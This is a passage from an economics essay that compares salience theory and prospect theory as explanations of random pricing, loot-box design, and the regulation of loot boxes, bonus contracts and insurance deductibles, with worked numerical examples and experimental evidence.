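Revenue also depends on the choice of salience function. If each state's weight is proportional to π × δ^(−σ), with a = 10 and δ = 0.7, the curvature condition still holds and the best high price is about $119. But revenue from the $100 good is only about $101.40, because the buyer no longer neglects small losses so completely.

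### What the rank-based version does to this result

In the rank-based version, the seller wants the free good to be more salient than the overcharge. With the example function, this happens whenever the gain from getting the good free, v, is larger than the overcharge. For v = 100, the high price must therefore be below $200. At δ = 0.7, the buyer accepts a price just under $200 if she pays it about 59% of the time and gets the good free otherwise, which earns the seller nearly 2v/(1 + δ), or $117.60. He can get as close to 2v/(1 + δ) as he likes but can't reach it, because at exactly $200 the gain and the loss are equally salient, so the buyer weights them by their probabilities and refuses.

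The seller can earn more by using more than two prices. Suppose he adds four prices between the main price and $200, each with a negligible chance. All four are more salient than the main price, so it falls from second to sixth in the ranking and its weight is multiplied by a further 0.7⁴. The buyer will now accept the offer even if the main price comes up about 86% of the time, which raises revenue to about $171. As the seller adds more of these prices, revenue approaches $200 for a good worth $100.

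It is implausible that a shop could double its revenue by adding prices it almost never charges. This prediction comes from the same flaw that made a ten-cent consolation prize lower the value of a lottery ticket, and here the flaw would largely determine the seller's design. Gan avoids it by using Lanzani's formulation, in which each state contributes to the sum separately. This leaves the smooth prediction, in which the profit is much smaller.

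### The same kind of offer under prospect theory

Gan finds that a buyer who follows cumulative prospect theory should also face a random price that is either zero or higher than the most she would pay at a posted price. This result comes from her weighting curve. Gan assumes that she treats the good as a gain and the payment as a separate loss, and that she values each dollar equally apart from loss aversion. If she is certain to get the good, she accepts a random price as long as its felt cost is at most v.

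The price can be treated as a stack of single dollars, each of which the buyer pays with some probability p. Each dollar brings the seller p on average, and she feels it as a loss of λ × w(p), where λ measures loss aversion. The seller wants the p that makes p/w(p) largest, because that is where she underweights the payment most. If μ is the largest value of this ratio, his revenue can't exceed μ × v/λ. To reach that limit, he must charge every dollar with the same probability, which means charging either one high price or nothing.

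With Tversky and Kahneman's median curve for losses, the best probability is about 77%, which the buyer treats as 64%. If λ is 1, so that a posted price earns v, the seller of a $100 good should charge about $156 with that probability and earn about $120. Loss aversion lowers the revenue from posted and random prices by the same proportion, so the random price still earns 20% more.

Prospect theory and salience theory thus lead to offers of the same form, but they imply different things about which goods suit such offers. In Gan's prospect-theory benchmark, the chance of a free good and the percentage gain are the same for a $10 book and a $10,000 car. In the smooth salience version, the chance of a free good falls as the good's value rises, and the percentage gain is almost zero for the car. A seller who tried random prices on cheap and expensive goods could in principle distinguish the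 two theories.

### When the seller can pay the buyer

So far, the lowest price the seller could charge was zero. If he can also pay the buyer, the purchase becomes a gamble with a jackpot, and the theories differ much more.

Azevedo and Gottlieb (2012), in *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences*, prove that a firm can extract arbitrarily high expected value by offering a gamble to a consumer who follows prospect theory. The result holds under conditions that virtually all the functional forms in the literature satisfy. They also show that for any lottery, there is another that makes both the firm and the consumer better off. No offer is therefore the best one, so the standard models of monopoly and competition have no equilibrium.

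For example, a consumer with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters would risk $1,000 for a one-in-a-million chance of winning about $36 million. The firm would pay out about $36 on average and keep about $964 of her $1,000. She would also accept if the stake and the jackpot were both a thousand times larger, so the firm can raise the stake as far as it likes. A rarer jackpot would cost the firm even less on average.

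In *Risk Robust Mechanism Design for a Prospect Theoretic Buyer*, Liu, Miller and Psomas start from the same problem in a setting with many goods. They observe that a seller can extract arbitrarily large revenue by offering extreme lotteries that appeal to a mildly optimistic buyer, so they study mechanisms that are robust to how buyers treat risk. Gan's ban on negative prices is a simpler remedy, and a realistic one for most shops.

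In the smooth salience version, Gan notes that the seller has no best offer once negative prices are possible, since he can always gain by adding a rarer and larger payment to the buyer. But with the example function his revenue still has a limit. The felt value of any net payoff z can be written as

z − a × z/(|z| + a).

The correction on the right is always smaller than a, whether z is a gain or a loss. If the average felt value is at least zero, the buyer's true average loss is less than a, so the seller's revenue is less than v + a.

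The seller can get close to that limit. Suppose v = 100 and a = 10, and he charges $200 but gives the buyer a chance of about one in 11,000 of ending up $1 million ahead. She accepts, and he earns about $109.09 on average. He can get closer to $110 by raising the price and making the jackpot even rarer, but no offer reaches it.

The rank-based version gives no such protection. Suppose the seller charges L dollars more than the good's value v and adds a rare jackpot that is more salient than the overcharge. The buyer discounts the overcharge by δ relative to the jackpot, so the seller need only return a share δ of it on average. His revenue approaches v + (1 − δ) × L. With an overcharge of $1,000 and δ = 0.7, he can earn about $400 from a good worth $100, and he can increase his revenue without limit by raising the overcharge. The rank-based model has much the same problem as prospect theory,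 though the seller keeps a smaller share of the overcharge. He keeps 30% when δ = 0.7, while a firm facing Tversky and Kahneman's median consumer keeps nearly all of it.

### What a bound on willingness to pay requires

Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster show in their Corollary 2 that a salient thinker's certainty equivalent for a binary lottery with a fixed expected value has an upper limit, whatever the lottery's variance and skewness. They present this bound as an advantage over prospect theory, and attribute it to their assumptions that salience has a maximum and a positive minimum.

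The example function has no positive minimum, yet it keeps the seller's revenue below *v* + *a*, so the limit does not correspond exactly to these assumptions. Revenue stays below the limit because salience approaches its maximum quickly. Large losses are so close to fully salient that the buyer overlooks less than *a* dollars of any one of them.

Having a maximum and a positive minimum is enough only if her losses are limited as well. Suppose the most salient state is never more than m times as salient as the least salient one, and the buyer can't lose more than K. No state's weight can then exceed m times its probability. It follows that a lottery with expected value E has a certainty equivalent of at most

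m × E + (m − 1) × K.

The seller's revenue is therefore at most v + (1 − 1/m) × K. If he can raise K without limit, the formula does not cap his revenue.

Some salience functions let revenue grow without limit. One is 2 − √(1 − σ), where σ is the example function. It ranks all states in the same order as σ and always lies between 1 and 2, so it meets all of Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster's conditions, but it approaches its maximum slowly. With a = 10 and a rare enough jackpot, an overcharge of $1,000 earns the seller up to about $50 more than v, and an overcharge of $100,000 earns up to about $500 more. By the same reasoning, a lottery with an expected value of zero can have an arbitrarily large certainty equivalent. So Corollary 2, which covers every variance at once, needs a further assumption, either a limit on losses or a condition on how fast salience levels off.

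This matters to a seller who chooses the stakes, but not much for ordinary lottery tickets, where a buyer can lose at most the ticket price. It doesn't affect their result that the premium for skewness disappears when the variance is fixed.

### What the buyer has to compare

Proposition 6 assumes that the buyer subtracts the price from the value of the good before judging how salient the outcome is. This assumption can matter a great deal, although Gan expects it not to, on the grounds that the seller would deliver the good for certain under any sensible version of the theory. Suppose the buyer instead compares the good with having no good, and the payment with paying nothing. A payment of T then has a felt cost of T²/(T + a), which rises faster and faster with T, so a random price hurts her more than its average would. The seller then does best by posting a price of v.

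Prospect theory has the opposite problem. With Tversky and Kahneman's median weighting curves and loss aversion of 2.25, the gain from a random price falls from 20% to about 2% once the buyer nets the good against the price. Gan proves that netting doesn't change the prospect-theory results if losses weigh no more than gains and the weighting curve is symmetric and the same for both. He takes this as a strong sign that the form of accounting is of secondary importance, though he grants that the assumptions are unrealistic.

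So each theory supports random prices mainly under its own accounting rule. Gan quotes Botond Kőszegi's argument that separate accounts seem more appropriate when people pay money for a physical product, while a single account suits laboratory experiments in which the "product" is also money. If Kőszegi is right, the single account that the salience result assumes is the less plausible rule for most shops. It would be more plausible for something with an obvious cash value, such as a gift card.

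The result also assumes that the buyer's only alternative is to buy nothing. If another shop sells the same $100 good for $90, she can gain $10 by buying there, and she compares every outcome with that $10. With a = 10, she refuses the offer with the $117.57 price. She would accept a price of $97 with a 3% chance of getting the good free, which earns the seller about $94 on average. That is about $4 more than he would earn by matching his rival's price, but less than he earned without a rival.

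The model doesn't include a budget either. A buyer with only $100 to spend can't pay $117.57, and if no price can exceed v, a random price can't earn more than v on average. The offers that approach v + a, or that exploit the jumps in the rank-based version, work only if the buyer can lose large sums and the seller can pay enormous jackpots. Real buyers and sellers have limited money, so the unbounded profits are better read as a reason for caution about the models than as a forecast.

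Finally, she has to pay the high price after an unlucky draw, although the good is worth less to her than that. The easiest solution is to take her money first. A shop could price the good at $117.57 and refund about one purchase in nine. (If the seller can spread the payments over many small draws, he doesn't need her to commit to the full price, which is how loot boxes work.)

Refunds keep the total price at zero or above, but Gan points out that resale can undo this restriction. A buyer who wins a valuable item and sells it has in effect received money. The seller could secretly buy these items back to keep their resale value high. A game company can block resale by preventing transfers between accounts, but a company such as Pop Mart, which sells fashion toys in boxes with hidden contents, can't stop its customers from trading the toys.

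### Do shoppers like random prices?

Some shops have tried something close to a random price. For a limited time in 2010, the German electronics chain Media Markt made every tenth purchase free, depending on the last digit of the receipt number. In 2007 the American retailer Jordan's Furniture promised refunds if the Boston Red Sox won baseball's World Series, and it received about 30,000 orders in almost six weeks. The Red Sox won, and one customer who had furnished his whole house got $40,000 back.

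In *When Retailing and Las Vegas Meet*, Mazar, Shampanier and Ariely (2016) tested whether such promotions work better than ordinary discounts. In six field and laboratory experiments, they compared a known chance of getting a purchase free with a sure discount of the same expected value, such as a 10% chance of paying nothing against 10% off. People were more likely to buy, and bought more, when offered the chance of a free purchase. The preference was fairly robust to changes in the price and the probability of winning.

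Earlier evidence gave reason to expect otherwise. Uri Gneezy and colleagues had reported in 2006 that people sometimes value a risky prospect below its worst possible outcome. On that evidence, shoppers should prefer paying the regular price to having a 10% chance of a free purchase.

Mazar and colleagues attribute the preference mainly to diminishing sensitivity to prices. If a price of x feels like x^0.88, cutting a $100 price to $90 lowers the felt price by about 8.9%, whereas a 10% chance of paying nothing lowers it by 10% on average. They found little evidence that shoppers were responding to the word "free", the novelty of the offer, or the convenience of not having to pay.

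A salient thinker would make the same choice. When she compares a sure price of $90 with a price of either nothing or $100, the $90 she might save stands out more than the extra $10 she might pay. In the rank-based version at δ = 0.7, the possible saving contributes 0.1 × 90 = 9 to the comparison and the possible extra cost contributes 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 = 6.3, so she takes the random price. At a = 0.1, she would prefer a chance of a free $10 item to the equivalent discount for any probability of winning up to about 93%. According to Mazar and colleagues, combining diminishing sensitivity with a standard probability-weighting curve instead predicts that shoppers should switch to the sure discount once the chance of winning exceeds 76%.

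The experiments are good evidence that a random discount can beat a sure one, but they don't show that a random price can earn more than v. A Media Markt customer never pays more than the regular price, and she presumably thinks the product is worth at least that much. Most of the time, Gan's offer charges the buyer more than the good is worth to her, and it relies on her barely noticing the excess. To test this, an experimenter would first establish the most each person would pay at a posted price, then see whether she accepts a higher price with an occasional refund. Mazar and colleagues studied purchases that people had already planned, which is a much easier setting for the seller.

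Prices that vary from week to week are not good evidence for the theory either. Paul Heidhues and Kőszegi showed in 2014 that a shop may also want random prices because its customers dislike losing a product they had expected to buy. Unlike Gan's buyers, who choose the uncertainty, those customers are hurt by it.

Gan offers two reasons why random prices are rare outside entertainment. Many consumers object to them as a form of gambling that exploits human weakness, and a seller must convince buyers that he will stick to the odds he announces. Salience theory suggests a third reason, that the extra profit may be too small to bother with. Even at a = 10, the seller of a $1,000 appliance would earn less than $8 more per sale, and losing a few customers who dislike the draw would cost him more than he gained.

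## Selling over time with loot boxes

If a seller sets the price at random, sometimes at zero and sometimes above what the good is worth, the buyer must commit to paying it before the draw. Video game companies avoid the need for this commitment by selling loot boxes. A player pays a small sum for a small chance of the item she wants, and after each box she can stop or buy another.

In the game Genshin Impact, which took $3 billion in its first year, a box costs about $2 and has a 0.6% chance of containing a given valuable weapon. A player who has bought 90 boxes without success gets the weapon anyway. About 58% of players who keep buying get that far, and the average player buys about 70 boxes, for about $139. (As a constant-chance equivalent, Gan gives 1.6% a box, which implies a slightly lower average of 62.5 boxes.)

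### Why bad luck changes the plan

A buyer who maximises expected utility can make a plan and keep to it. If she decides to buy up to ten boxes, losing on the first five gives her no reason to reconsider, because she allowed for that possibility when she made the plan. The losses rule out some outcomes and raise the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Since expected utility weights each outcome in proportion to its probability, this doesn't change how she ranks her remaining options.

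A weighting curve breaks this proportion. The prospect-theory buyer was offered a $100 good at a price of $156 with probability 77%, and for free otherwise. Before the draw she treats 77% as 64%, so the payment feels like $100 and she accepts. After an unlucky draw the probability is 100%, so the payment feels like $156 and she wants to leave, even though she has learned nothing about the good or the odds. Economists call this reversal dynamic inconsistency.

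When the chance of winning is small, the same curve leads her to keep buying. Tversky and Kahneman's median curve turns a 1% chance into 5.5%, so a box with a 1% chance of a $100 good feels worth $5.50. A plan to buy up to 100 such boxes succeeds 63% of the time, which feels like 49%, and she would never agree to it at $5.50 a box. But she decides on one box at a time, and after each loss the next box's 1% chance again feels like 5.5%.

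The outcome depends on whether the buyer predicts her own later choices correctly. A naive buyer believes each time that she will stick to her current plan, while a sophisticated buyer foresees what she will want after each loss and accepts only a plan she will still be willing to follow.

### Gan's two results for prospect theory

Gan proves that the seller's best scheme for a naive buyer is a loot box with the same chance of winning in every period. Each time, she thinks the box she is buying will be her last, but she keeps buying until she wins. If she ever declines, the seller ends the sale for good. He can also make the price of each box random, as in the one-shot offer.

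The proof divides time into stretches during which the buyer expects to keep purchasing. At the start of each stretch, her plan must look acceptable to her, so the seller can't collect more in that stretch than the one-shot optimum multiplied by the weight she gives to winning in it. He therefore does best to repeatedly sell her the chance of winning that she overweights most relative to its size. If she doesn't win a round, he loses only time, because he can sell her the same chance again.

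If delay didn't matter, the seller would keep making the boxes smaller, and under Tversky and Kahneman's curve his revenue would be unlimited. Discounting stops this. Suppose each period of waiting reduces the value of money and of the good by 1%. With the median curve, the seller does best with about a 1.3% chance of winning per box, and he earns about 2.8 times as much as from the one-shot offer.

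A sophisticated buyer is much harder to exploit. Gan shows that the seller's best scheme for her starts with boxes and ends, after enough failures, with a sale at the full price v. In a version with only one box, the seller charges $29 for a 16% chance of getting a good she values at $100, and offers it for $100 if she loses. She pays the $29 for certain, and the 84% chance of paying $100 feels like 71%, so the whole plan feels like a cost of $100. If she loses, the good is still worth $100 to her, so she has no reason to leave. The seller earns $29 + 0.84 × $100, or $113 on average.

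The seller wants to collect all the money with the probability the buyer underweights most, around 77%. He can't charge more than v at the end, because she would walk away, so he collects as much of the rest as he can in the boxes shortly before the end. In the full solution, each box leaves her just willing to continue.

Gan also calculates what simpler schemes earn from a sophisticated buyer. In the table, γ is the parameter of the weighting curve (lower values mean more distortion), and a posted price would earn $100.

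| γ | Boxes with a constant chance | Boxes with a guarantee | Boxes, then full price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $80 | $152 | $158 |
| 0.60 | $83 | $128 | $132 |
| 0.70 | $87 | $115 | $117 |

Loot boxes with a constant chance of winning earn less than a posted price, because a sophisticated buyer foresees a small risk of a very long losing streak and overweights it. Guaranteeing a win after a set number of tries, as Genshin Impact does, removes that risk and earns about 90% of the extra profit the best scheme would.

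Games of this type used constant chances until 2016, when Granblue Fantasy introduced a guarantee after 300 boxes. Most later games copied it, and newer ones set their terms so that more players reach the guarantee. Gan takes this as a sign that the industry is converging on the best design for buyers with a weighting curve. But guarantees may also have spread because China began requiring companies in 2016 to tell players the maximum number of boxes they would need to buy for a given item, or because, as Gan suggests, players welcomed a free item at the end as generous. The spread of guarantees is therefore weak evidence that players are sophisticated.

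For salient thinkers, Gan proves only the one-shot result. He conjectures that the best design for selling over time "remains similar under a proper specification of salience theory".

### A salient thinker who can stop at any time

*Optimal Stopping in a Dynamic Salience Model* (Dertwinkel-Kalt and Frey, 2024) comes closest to a dynamic salience model. It describes a person who holds an asset and decides when to sell it, rather than a firm selling to a buyer. The asset's price moves continuously and at random around a steady trend, called the drift. The drift is zero or negative, so on average the person gains nothing by waiting.

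She uses the smooth version of salience theory, and an extra dollar may be worth slightly less to her the richer she is. She is also naive. At every moment she compares selling plans, one at a time, with selling at the current price. If any plan seems better, she holds the asset, even if she had earlier planned to sell at this point.

With linear utility and no drift, she never sells. She can always plan to sell if the price falls by a few cents or rises by ten dollars, whichever comes first. This plan has the same expected value as selling now, but she prefers it because the rare ten-dollar gain stands out more than the small loss. When the price falls by a few cents, she makes a new plan of the same kind.

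But she sells at once if the price tends to fall fast enough, because the chance of reaching the gain becomes too small and salience can inflate it only by a limited factor. Cumulative prospect theory has no such limit. Sebastian Ebert and Philipp Strack showed in 2015 that a naive gambler with the usual weighting curves never stops, however unfavourable the odds, because she can always find a plan with a rarer and more overweighted gain. A person with ordinary concave utility sells immediately even when the drift is zero.

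Dertwinkel-Kalt and Frey tested these predictions in Cologne in January 2020. Each of 158 participants made decisions about six assets, which started at 100 points (worth €10) and ran for up to ten seconds. Participants set an upper and a lower selling price, and could pause and change them at no cost. When the asset reached one of these prices, they could sell or set new prices. Before each decision they learned the drift and watched sample price paths.

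| Average change per second | Sold at once | Held for all ten seconds | Average holding time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7% | 19.0% | 6.3 seconds |
| −1 point | 9.5% | 8.9% | 5.0 seconds |
| −3 points | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.8 seconds |
| −5 points | 22.2% | 5.1% | 3.0 seconds |
| −10 points | 27.2% | 3.8% | 2.0 seconds |
| −20 points | 41.1% | 1.3% | 0.7 seconds |

Neither concave expected utility nor the usual form of prospect theory predicts this gradual response. Participants' plans also mostly fit the model. Among those who didn't sell at once, 65% of first plans set the lower selling price closer to the current price than the upper one, which makes a small loss likely and a larger gain less likely. Participants often didn't keep to these plans. The price fell through the original lower limit without a sale in 35% of cases, but rose through the upper limit without a sale in only 12%. Participants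 who chose skewed lotteries in separate one-off choices also tended to choose skewed selling plans.

The experiment is better evidence for naivety and a moderate taste for skewness than for salience. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Frey concede that they can't show that salience is the mechanism. Prospect theory predicts the same skewed plans, and almost any model in which people differ would predict that fewer of them hold an asset that falls faster. The registered plan, *Optimal Stopping in a Dynamic Salience Model* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Frey and Köster, 2021), used a linear value function. With that function, a salient thinker should hold the zero-drift asset to the end, but only 19% did. The published version lets the value function curve, so a salient thinker may or may not start, and may or may not stop early.

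The prediction that she refuses a steeply falling asset also holds only if salience has a positive minimum, which Dertwinkel-Kalt and Frey assume. The example function has no positive minimum, and the prediction reverses. (This calculation, like those about boxes below, is original.) Suppose she plans to sell if the price drops by a tiny amount ε or rises by $10. For small ε, her chance of reaching the gain first is roughly proportional to ε, but her felt loss is roughly proportional to ε², because a smaller loss is also less salient. With a small enough ε, the plan looks attractive however fast the price tends to fall, so she never sells, just like Ebert and Strack's gambler.

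### Selling boxes to a naive salient thinker

Loot boxes usually bring a small loss and rarely a gain, so the same detail of the salience function matters to a seller. Suppose the good is worth $100 to a naive buyer, and each box has a 1.6% chance of containing it. She compares buying one last box with stopping, and ignores the money she has already spent. The seller charges the highest price she will accept, and she buys 62.5 boxes on average.

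In the rank-based version with δ = 0.7, winning is more salient than losing, and she will pay up to $2.27 a box. In total she pays about $142 on average. If p is the chance of winning, the general formula is

v / (p + (1 − p) × δ),

which is always below v/δ. However small the boxes are, she never pays more than about $143 on average.

In the smooth version with the example function and a = 10, she accepts a box when

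p × (v − t)² / (v − t + a) ≥ (1 − p) × t² / (t + a),

where t is the price of the box. At a 1.6% chance the highest acceptable price is $4.52, so she pays about $282 on average for a good worth $100 to her. For very small p, the average total is approximately

v × √(a / ((v + a) × p)),

so dividing the chance by 100 multiplies the total by about ten. It grows without limit as the boxes shrink.

The next table compares these totals with two others. The first is for a smooth version in which salience has a positive minimum and weights are proportional to π × δ^(−σ), again with a = 10 and δ = 0.7. The second is for a prospect-theory buyer with Tversky and Kahneman's median curve for gains and no loss aversion.

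| Chance per box | Rank-based | Smooth, example function | Smooth, positive minimum | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | $134 | $126 | $108 | $146 |
| 1.6% | $142 | $282 | $129 | $449 |
| 0.16% | $143 | $795 | $137 | $1,190 |
| 0.016% | $143 | $2,420 | $138 | $3,000 |

More generally, if the most salient outcome is never more than m times as salient as the least salient one, a naive buyer who considers one box at a time pays less than m × v on average. If salience has no positive minimum, no such m exists. The buyer then barely notices a price of a few cents, even when she pays it thousands of times.

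For naive buyers, Gan's conjecture is therefore sensitive to how salience is modeled. Constant-chance boxes earn more than a posted price in every column, so the form of the scheme may well carry over. But its profit ranges from modest to unlimited, depending on how salient a payment of a few cents is compared with one of several dollars. The classic experiments on salience used stakes of $20 and up, so they provide almost no evidence on that comparison.

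The rank-based limit also depends on the assumption that she thinks about only one more box. If she considers buying up to two, winning on the first and winning on the second are separate states, both more salient than losing twice, so losing drops to third in the ranking. She will now pay $2.74 a box, or $171 in total. If she considers up to seven, she will pay $7 a box, or about $438 in total. These increases again come from the jumps in the ranking that Kontek criticised. In the smooth versions, longer plans don't raise the price she will accept here, because two losses together feel more than twice as bad as one.

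For a sophisticated salient thinker, Gan's conjecture seems more likely to hold. In the smooth version with the example function and a = 10, the seller could charge about $14.40 for a 10% chance of the $100 good, then offer the good for $100 if the buyer loses. This earns about $104.40 on average, nearly as much as the one-shot offer. A long run of small constant-chance boxes would earn about $98. Boxes followed by a sale at full price therefore do better than constant boxes, as they do under prospect theory, but nobody has proved that selling this way is the best scheme.

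Dertwinkel-Kalt and Frey's own result for sophisticated people seems to point the other way. A sophisticated person who can only set upper and lower selling prices never holds an asset with zero or negative drift. The asset's price has to climb towards her upper limit, and just below that limit a possible fall is more salient than the small remaining gain, so she would sell early. She foresees this, so the plan no longer appeals to her. By contrast, a loot box delivers the whole prize at once, so there is no point along the way at which she would rather stop.

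The calculation also gives a rough idea of who would buy at Genshin Impact's prices. A standard buyer would start buying boxes only if the weapon were worth at least $139 to her, the average cost of getting it. A naive salient thinker with a = 10 would start if it were worth at least about $66 to her, and would then spend $139 on average. In the rank-based version with δ = 0.7, a buyer who considered one box at a time and ignored the guarantee would start only if the weapon were worth at least about $234 to her.

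### What loot-box buyers believe about the odds

Salience theory assumes that buyers know the odds, but many games make them hard to know. Cordes, Dertwinkel-Kalt and Werner (2024), in *What drives demand for loot boxes*, studied two common practices. Games often give odds only for broad groups of prizes, and they often announce other players' rare wins but not ordinary results.

Participants said how much they would pay for lotteries with a 1% chance of a large prize of 100 to 180 coins, a larger chance of 10 coins, and otherwise nothing. Some saw all the odds, some saw only the total chance of winning something, and some saw all the odds along with the five best results from 400 draws. Hiding the separate odds and showing the best results each raised the average willingness to pay by roughly 45%, and doing both doubled it.

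Participants also estimated how often they would win the large prize in 100 draws. The two practices inflated these estimates, and the differences in willingness to pay were no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the estimates. People who saw only the total chance tended to split it evenly between the two prizes. When the researchers told some participants that the split was uneven and gave them unbiased information, their estimates fell but their willingness to pay didn't, which fits less well with the idea that inflated estimates raised willingness to pay.

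The researchers chose how to present the odds in that experiment, but in *Deceptively Framed Lotteries in Consumer Markets* (Dertwinkel-Kalt, Normann and colleagues, 2025), which had 802 participants, those acting as sellers made the choice. Of the sellers who could hide the odds, show selected wins or do both, more than 80% used at least one of these practices. Buyers were willing to pay up to six times a lottery's expected value, and inflated beliefs explained the whole increase in willingness to pay over lotteries with transparent odds. Sellers expected this and raised their prices.

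Mistaken beliefs can lead a buyer to overpay heavily even when salience does not distort the decision weights. One of the experiment's lotteries offered a 1% chance of 120 coins, a 29% chance of 10 coins and otherwise nothing, so its expected value was 4.1 coins. A buyer who saw only the total 30% chance of winning, and assumed the two prizes were equally likely, would value the lottery at 19.5 coins, nearly five times as much. A rank-based salient thinker with δ = 0.7 who knew the odds would value any lottery with these three outcomes at no more than about twice its expected value.

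These experiments therefore don't test salience theory, and they suggest that it explains only part of what people spend on loot boxes. They also use money prizes and leave out the graphics and suspense of a real game. Still, participants' willingness to pay was related to how much they reported overspending on real loot boxes, even after Cordes and colleagues controlled for their gambling habits.

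### Rules on odds, caps and resale

China has the most detailed rules. Game publishers there must disclose the chance of each prize. A 2016 regulation made them state how many boxes would guarantee an item and limited how many a player could buy in a day. In 2023 China extended similar disclosure rules to toys sold in boxes with hidden contents and banned their sale to young children.

Elsewhere the rules are looser. Germany mainly requires labels on games that contain loot boxes. Cordes and colleagues consider this inadequate because a label doesn't change the design of the boxes. In the United States, the publisher of Genshin Impact agreed in January 2025 to pay $20 million to settle Federal Trade Commission charges. It also agreed to disclose odds and to stop selling loot boxes to players under 16 without a parent's consent. Britain's government has called for a similar consent rule for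 children, and in 2023 Spain was considering proof of age and compulsory spending limits.

Disclosing the odds should help buyers who misjudge them, if buyers can see the chance of each prize and not just of each group of prizes. In Apex Legends, for instance, players see a 7.4% chance of at least one item from the top group but not the chance of any particular item. Even full disclosure would not help a salient thinker, who overpays even when she knows the odds.

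A cap on the number of boxes helps her more. Without one, about 3% of naive buyers who pay $4.52 for each box with a 1.6% chance of winning spend more than $1,000 on the $100 good. If the seller had to deliver the good by the 90th box at the same price per box, nobody would spend more than $407, and average spending would fall from $282 to about $216. Gan recommends such a limit on similar grounds, since the seller's best scheme for a naive prospect-theory buyer puts no ceiling on what she may pay.

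Resale can turn a loot box into a gamble for money. Some items from boxes in the game Counter-Strike have sold for more than $1 million. In 2018 the Dutch gambling authority examined ten games and found that four broke the law because players could trade the prizes outside the game. It considered the other six legal and compared them to small-scale bingo. In March 2022 the country's highest administrative court weakened the authority's approach by ruling that the player packs in the football game FIFA needed no gambling licence, since they were part of a larger game of skill.

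Gan supports treating resale as the dividing line and suggests that regulators could block it in video games. But the survey study *Paying for loot boxes is linked to problem gambling* found this link whether or not players could cash out their prizes. Its data can't show whether loot boxes cause gambling problems or attract people who already have them. Either way, many of the players most at risk would still buy boxes if regulators banned only resale.

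## Bonuses, deductibles and lottery rewards in contracts

Loot boxes split one purchase into many small payments, and so do many ordinary contracts. A household that switches to a new electricity supplier in Germany usually pays the same amount every month and receives one large bonus, often about 60 days after signing. The bonus is hard to explain with standard theory, because it costs money to administer and the supplier could take the same sum off the monthly bills instead.

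### One large bonus, many small charges

Dertwinkel-Kalt, Köster and Peiseler (2019), in *Attention-driven demand for bonus contracts*, explain these bonuses by what customers notice. In their model, a customer values a service at v, makes N regular payments of p and may receive a bonus of b. She treats each payment date as a separate attribute of the contract and compares it with not signing. An amount x gets a weight g(x) that rises with x, so she signs if

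N × g(p) × p ≤ g(v) × v + g(b) × b.

In the simplest case, g(x) = x and every amount counts as its square. Twenty-four payments of $5 then count as 24 × 5² = 600, while a single payment of $120 counts as 120² = 14,400. A firm therefore does best to spread its charges evenly and pay any bonus in one lump sum. The model caps the bonus because a very large one would make customers suspicious or tempt them to take the money and break the contract.

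A monopolist doesn't always want to pay a bonus. With g(x) = x, 24 payments and a bonus of $120, the most it can collect is as follows. (These figures, and the later calculations for salient thinkers, are original unless a source is named.)

| Value of the service | Total charges, no bonus | Total charges with the bonus | Charges minus the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $490 | $765 | $645 |
| $400 | $1,960 | $2,046 | $1,926 |

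The bonus increases the monopolist's profit on the cheap service but not on the expensive one. Customers of the expensive service already pay about $82 a month, enough to attract attention, and raising those payments to fund a bonus makes them stand out more. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues calculate that the monopolist never gains from a $120 bonus if it would otherwise charge more than $57.50 a month.

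The table also shows that g(x) = x is much too strong, since nobody pays $490 for something worth $100 to her. A square-root weight is reported to be consistent with experimental evidence, but even that gives $288, so the model is more useful for choosing the form of a contract than for setting its price.

Competing firms pay the maximum bonus whatever the service is worth. Suppose the service costs nothing to supply and each bonus costs $10 to administer. Firms that break even charge $130 over 24 months, or $5.42 a month, and pay a $120 bonus. A rival could offer the service free without a bonus, but customers would turn it down, because the bonus counts for 14,400 and the payments for only 704. They therefore pay a net $10 for a service they could have had free. If the service is valuable, a monopolist would not offer a bonus, so competition makes this waste worse.

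The evidence for this comes from electricity, telephone and bank contracts. Many customers never consider switching, so their existing supplier is in effect a monopolist. As the model predicts, these customers typically get no bonus, while new ones get cash or a smartphone. Rival theories fit less well, because impatient customers would want the bonus at once rather than after 60 days, and a firm that had to compensate people for the trouble of switching could lower its monthly charge instead. But the paper calls this evidence anecdotal, and another explanation is possible. Customers often have to apply for the bonus, and if some forget, an advertised $120 bonus costs the firm less than that per customer on average.

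### Would a salient thinker want the bonus?

The bonus model uses Kőszegi and Szeidl's theory of focusing, which, unlike salience theory, does not include diminishing sensitivity. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues chose this theory because salience theory can predict a preference for either concentrated or dispersed payments, depending on the context.

An example shows how much depends on that choice. To apply the salience rule to options with several attributes, Köster multiplies the difference between the options in each attribute by its salience and adds the results. Suppose a customer is choosing between the competitive bonus contract and the free service. With the example salience function and a = 10, the bonus adds 110.8 and the payments subtract 45.7, so she signs the bonus contract. With a = 0.1, the figures are 119.9 and 127.6, so she takes the free service. When a is that small, paying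 $5 instead of nothing is almost as salient as receiving $120 instead of nothing.

The experiments on price and quality mostly contradicted focusing theory, so a theory of contracts based on it is uncertain. The evidence for focusing is stronger when payments are spread over time. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that people treat payments weeks apart as separate but add up payments on the same day. In other experiments, splitting a price into parts without spreading them over time did not change what people would pay.

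### Insuring a rare loss

An insurance contract spreads payments over contingencies instead of dates. A salient thinker with a = 0.1 refuses fair insurance against a 1% chance of losing $10,000, but she accepts it once a is above about 2. At a = 10, the $10,000 loss has a salience of 0.98 and the $100 premium has a salience of 0.91. She will then pay up to $142 for full cover in the rank-based version with δ = 0.7, and up to about $107 in the smooth version.

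An insurer would not want to give this buyer a deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays herself. With a $500 deductible, the expected claim falls from $100 to $95, but the most she will pay for the policy falls to about $80 in the rank-based version of the model and $93 in the smooth one. The policy no longer removes the whole loss, so the loss stands out less to her and the premium stands out relatively more. The insurer's best offer is full cover, if it can't pay out more than the loss.

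Real policies have deductibles for another reason. Insurers cannot perfectly observe how well people look after their homes, and a customer who bears part of a loss has a reason to prevent it (Liberty Street Economics, 2026). The practical question is therefore how large a deductible people choose and how much extra they pay for a small one.

### Paying too much for a low deductible

Sydnor (2010), in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, found that most home insurance customers paid well above expected value for a low deductible. Ordinary risk aversion would have to be implausibly strong to explain this.

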